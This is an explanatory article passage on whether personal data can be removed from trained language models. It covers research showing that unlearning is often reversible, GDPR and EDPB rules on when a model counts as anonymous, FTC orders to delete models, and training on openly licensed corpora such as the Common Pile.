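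### Why suppressed text often returns

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether gradient-based forgetting lasts. One method lowered a model's accuracy on the material it was meant to forget from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of fine-tuning on that material raised accuracy back to about 77%.

That test is harsh, since even a model that had never seen the material would learn something from training on it. But fine-tuning on other text also restored the model's performance, only more slowly. According to the researchers, a small change near the end of the model's calculation can suppress an answer while leaving the model's internal representation of the subject mostly intact, so later training only has to undo that change. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which storing the parameters less precisely, a routine way to make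 a model cheaper to run, brought back "forgotten" information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax, the structure of sentences, as a hidden cause of such failures.

Even when a method works, Colm has little way of knowing. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested whether 11 methods removed the requested data, preserved the model's other knowledge, hid the deletion request, and produced evidence for the person who made it. None passed all four tests. The only method that preserved the other knowledge failed to hide the deletion, so an attacker could have noticed the model's odd behavior on the deleted text.

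For evidence, the researchers measure how much less probable the deleted text has become:

G = average of (log p before − log p after)

taken over the tokens of the text. A large G for Colm's posts and a G near zero for other people's would show that the company had changed something specific to him. But the company does the calculation, and a drop in probability doesn't prove that the information has gone. The researchers' own solution makes this plain. It drafts answers with the original model and rejects those that resemble the deleted text, so the company has to keep running the model that learned it.

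### After people have downloaded the model

If the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can still delete Colm's blog from its corpus and release a cleaner version, but it can't recall the old one. People who have a copy can run it without the filters, and may accidentally restore suppressed text when they fine-tune the model for something else.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. One of these exceptions usually applies when there have been thousands of anonymous downloads. Colm could in theory write to each company that runs a copy, but he has no list of them.

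### When a model counts as anonymous

Colm's legal rights over a finished model depend on whether it still contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract a person's data directly from the model, and very unlikely that the data would appear in its answers, whether or not the user was looking for it. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, so a model that anyone can download needs more testing than one that only a company's staff can reach. Filters mainly help with the second condition. If a developer can't document that its measures work, a regulator can find that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule.

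A model can memorize a passage and still pass this test. Cooper and colleagues found that a passage from a book could count as memorized by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B even if the probability of the model producing it was as low as 10⁻²⁷, which is too low for anyone to run the model often enough to see it appear. The experiment on Enron addresses is more worrying for developers because it suggests that a model could pass the test today and fail it after unrelated training.

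The opinion then considers what happens if a developer had no legal ground for the training:

| What happens to the model | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| It still contains personal data, and the developer uses it | Regulators decide case by case; if the developer relies on legitimate interest again, the earlier violation counts against it |
| It still contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company must have checked properly whether the model came from unlawful training, for example by looking for a court ruling |
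| The developer makes it anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier violation doesn't make that unlawful |

Regulators can still punish the original training in all three situations. They can fine the developer, order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. They must keep the order proportionate, taking into account the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and whether retraining would fix the problem. It seems unlikely that a regulator would order a large model erased over one blog. The rule on anonymous models also leaves a gap in protection for people who object to purpose drift itself. A developer could train on Colm's blog unlawfully, pay a fine, and keep using what the model learned, provided the model is truly anonymous.

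### American orders to delete models

The FTC has already made companies destroy models. Its best-known cases involving stored photos and children's data had different results:

| Case | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Developing face recognition with photos that people had stored in its Ever app, and keeping photos from closed accounts | Delete the photos from closed accounts, face data used without express consent, and all models developed with users' photos |
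| WW's Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting information from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million |
| Amazon's Alexa, 2023 | Keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to carry out parents' deletion requests in full | Delete inactive children's accounts and certain recordings, stop using data that people had asked it to delete to build or improve products, and pay $25 million |

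The Alexa order did the least about existing models. It restricted Amazon's future use of the recordings but didn't require the company to destroy speech models it had already trained.

The FTC relied largely on the companies to confirm their own compliance. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and had to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC can demand documents and question staff, which gives a company good reason to tell the truth. But the agency hasn't published any technical inspection, and outsiders can't tell whether someone kept a copy of the parameters or used an old model's answers to train a new one. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model that used none of the app's photos, so the order may have had little effect on its business.

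No order of this kind appears to have covered a large general-purpose model. The models in these cases were built for narrow tasks, and much of their data came from the companies' own users. A chatbot's developer would argue that destroying a model trained on trillions of tokens because of one bad source is disproportionate, and most judges would probably take that argument seriously. Even Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books required the company to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

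### Training on openly licensed text

Since removal works so poorly, some researchers try to avoid the problem by choosing training data more carefully. In June 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, patents, parliamentary debates and old books.

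The team trained a model called Comma, with seven billion parameters, on one trillion tokens of this text, which makes it comparable to Meta's first Llama model of the same size. Comma scored about 42% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against Llama's 35%, and it also wrote better code. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it scored about 63% against Llama's 76%. The researchers suggest that their corpus contains too little writing like Colm's, the kind found on personal blogs and hobby sites.

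Both are far behind newer models. Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger, scores about 77% on MMLU, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of data quantity than about the effect of licenses. Open corpora are also limited in size, and the team had to repeat its sources to train a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens.

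Another approach is to train on the ordinary web but respect websites' refusals. The Swiss developers of Apertus applied websites' recent robots.txt rules to crawls from earlier years, so a site that began refusing crawlers in 2024 could also keep its 2015 pages out of the training data. In experiments with small models in 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues found that leaving out such sites made almost no difference to general knowledge, though removing major publishers hurt performance in specialized fields such as biomedicine. However, this approach protects only people whose website has refused, and few people ever opt out for themselves.

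An open license doesn't settle the question of purpose either. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange answers, which their writers allowed anyone to reuse, but mostly years before chatbots existed. Colm's blog would normally be excluded because it is under ordinary copyright. If he had chosen an open license in 2012 so that carers' groups could reprint his advice, the blog, including his father's diagnosis, would have qualified.

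Developers can avoid purpose drift by asking people to contribute data specifically for AI training. Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice, for example, read sentences aloud so that developers can train speech recognition. Nobody appears to have built a competitive general-purpose chatbot using only writing that people contributed for that purpose.
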